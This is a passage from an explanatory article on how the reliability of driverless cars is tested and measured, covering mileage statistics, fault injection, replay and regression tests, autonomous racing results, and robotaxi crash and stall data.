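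The rule assumes that the test roads resemble the real ones and that nobody changes the software during the test. Boss drove more than 3,000 km (about 1,900 miles) autonomously during testing and development. If it had never failed over that distance, the rule would have supported a failure rate below one per 620 miles. But Urmson and colleagues do not claim that Boss had no failures, and the software kept changing. Boss then needed its recovery system 17 times in the final.

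The rule also applies only to cars chosen before the start. The five finishers of 2005 drove 660 miles between them without a race-ending failure, but they were singled out after the race, and a car with such a failure could not have finished.

### Tests that make rare faults appear

Unplugging a lidar takes a minute and is a faster way to test how a car handles a dropout than driving until one happens. If a lidar drops out once every 1,000 miles on average, a team has to drive about 3,000 miles for a 95% chance of observing at least one dropout.

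In fault injection, engineers cause failures on purpose and observe how the car responds. They can stop a sensor's messages, freeze its values, delay its data or add a constant error. Testing each of Boss's 17 sensors with each of these four faults would take 68 tests. Testing every pair of sensors with every combination of faults would take another 2,176. At ten minutes per test, the single faults would take 11 hours and the pairs 15 days, so the team would have to run most of the pairs in simulation.

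Fault injection doesn't measure how often a fault occurs, and it covers only faults that someone has thought of. Testers can learn more by disabling shared parts as well as single sensors. Cutting the power to RASCAL's USB hubs would have shown that the car could lose its obstacle and position data together.

Replay feeds recorded sensor data to a new version of the software. Engineers can use it to check whether the new version still detects every obstacle, without driving the route again. It works poorly for testing driving decisions, because if the new software brakes where the old one didn't, the recorded data still show the scene as if the car had driven on. A simulator can calculate what the sensors would have measured instead, but it needs a good model of details such as dust.

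Replay can also hide timing faults, because a fast office computer may deliver every recorded message on time. Stanley's delayed lidar data would show up only if the replay reproduced the original delays and the load on the car's computers.

Long runs expose faults that build up over time, such as memory leaks, overheating and loose connectors. Tests also have to cover varied conditions. Sandstorm spent much of its 2004 run driving east into the rising sun. Glare spoiled most of the images from its stereo cameras, a problem that a team testing only in the afternoon would have missed.

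Regression tests recreate the conditions of past failures after every change to the software. For Talos, one such test would place a stopped car near an intersection and check that the software no longer calculates an infinite arrival time. Another might replay the moment when Boss's list of vehicles was out of date. These tests take little effort to repeat, and they show when a later change has undone a repair.

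None of these methods proves that a car is safe. In 2009 the Boss team wrote that neither systems engineering nor automated software checking could yet validate such a complex vehicle.

### Driverless racing since 2021

Newer races remove one weakness of the DARPA results, because every team gets the same type of car. In the Indy Autonomous Challenge, which began in Indianapolis in October 2021, university teams program identical Dallara race cars. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) won the first event, averaging about 136 mph over two laps. The cars drove separately and had to avoid fixed obstacles, although the organisers had originally planned to race them all together.

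In January 2022, pairs of cars took turns overtaking each other in Las Vegas at rising speeds. PoliMOVE, a team from the Polytechnic University of Milan, won when TUM's car spun in the final. At such speeds the software has to estimate how much grip the tyres have, which was a smaller problem for the slow DARPA cars.

The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League held its first race in April 2024, with four cars in the final. The leader reportedly spun, and cars behind it stopped because the rules banned overtaking under a yellow flag. Those cars may have had no fault. Like Waymo's cars at dark junctions, they stopped because they followed a cautious rule that nobody had tested in that situation.

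Six cars raced in the league's second final, in November 2025, and TUM won again. The car that had been leading reportedly hit a slower one it was about to lap. Talos also hit slow-moving cars, but similar accidents don't show that the software made the same mistake. Showing that would require logs from both cars, which Fletcher and colleagues had for 2007.

These races suggest that robot cars still have difficulty judging other cars and handling unplanned situations, and that simple programming errors, like the one blamed for the Roborace crash, remain a problem. The races are weak evidence about failure rates because a 50-mile race without a failure supports only a rate below one failure per 17 miles, and because the teams know the track in advance.

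### What robotaxi data measure

Robotaxis drive enough miles to produce useful crash statistics. In a 2025 paper, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The company was studying its own cars, but the paper passed peer review, and outsiders can check much of the data because US operators have to report crashes to NHTSA.

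Even that distance is too short to compare death rates. Human drivers would cause about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles at the national average. By the rule of three, a robotaxi fleet with no deaths over the same distance could still have a true rate of up to 5.3 deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times the human rate.

Crash data also miss dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had passed stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about 20 cases using cameras on its buses. Some happened after Waymo had updated the software to fix the problem. A regression test based on the earlier cases might have shown that the update was not enough.

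Stalls are even harder to count. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and a car stalls in a traffic lane once every 20,000 miles. The fleet would block a lane 100 times a week, but a stall would appear in the crash data only if another vehicle hit the stopped car. Nobody systematically records how often human drivers block a lane, so there is no good human figure for comparison.

The reports of immobilised cars that California now requires could fill part of this gap. They would be most useful if they gave the place, length and cause of each stop. A server fault that stops 100 cars leaves the city with 100 blocked lanes, but an engineer estimating how often the server fails should count it as one failure.
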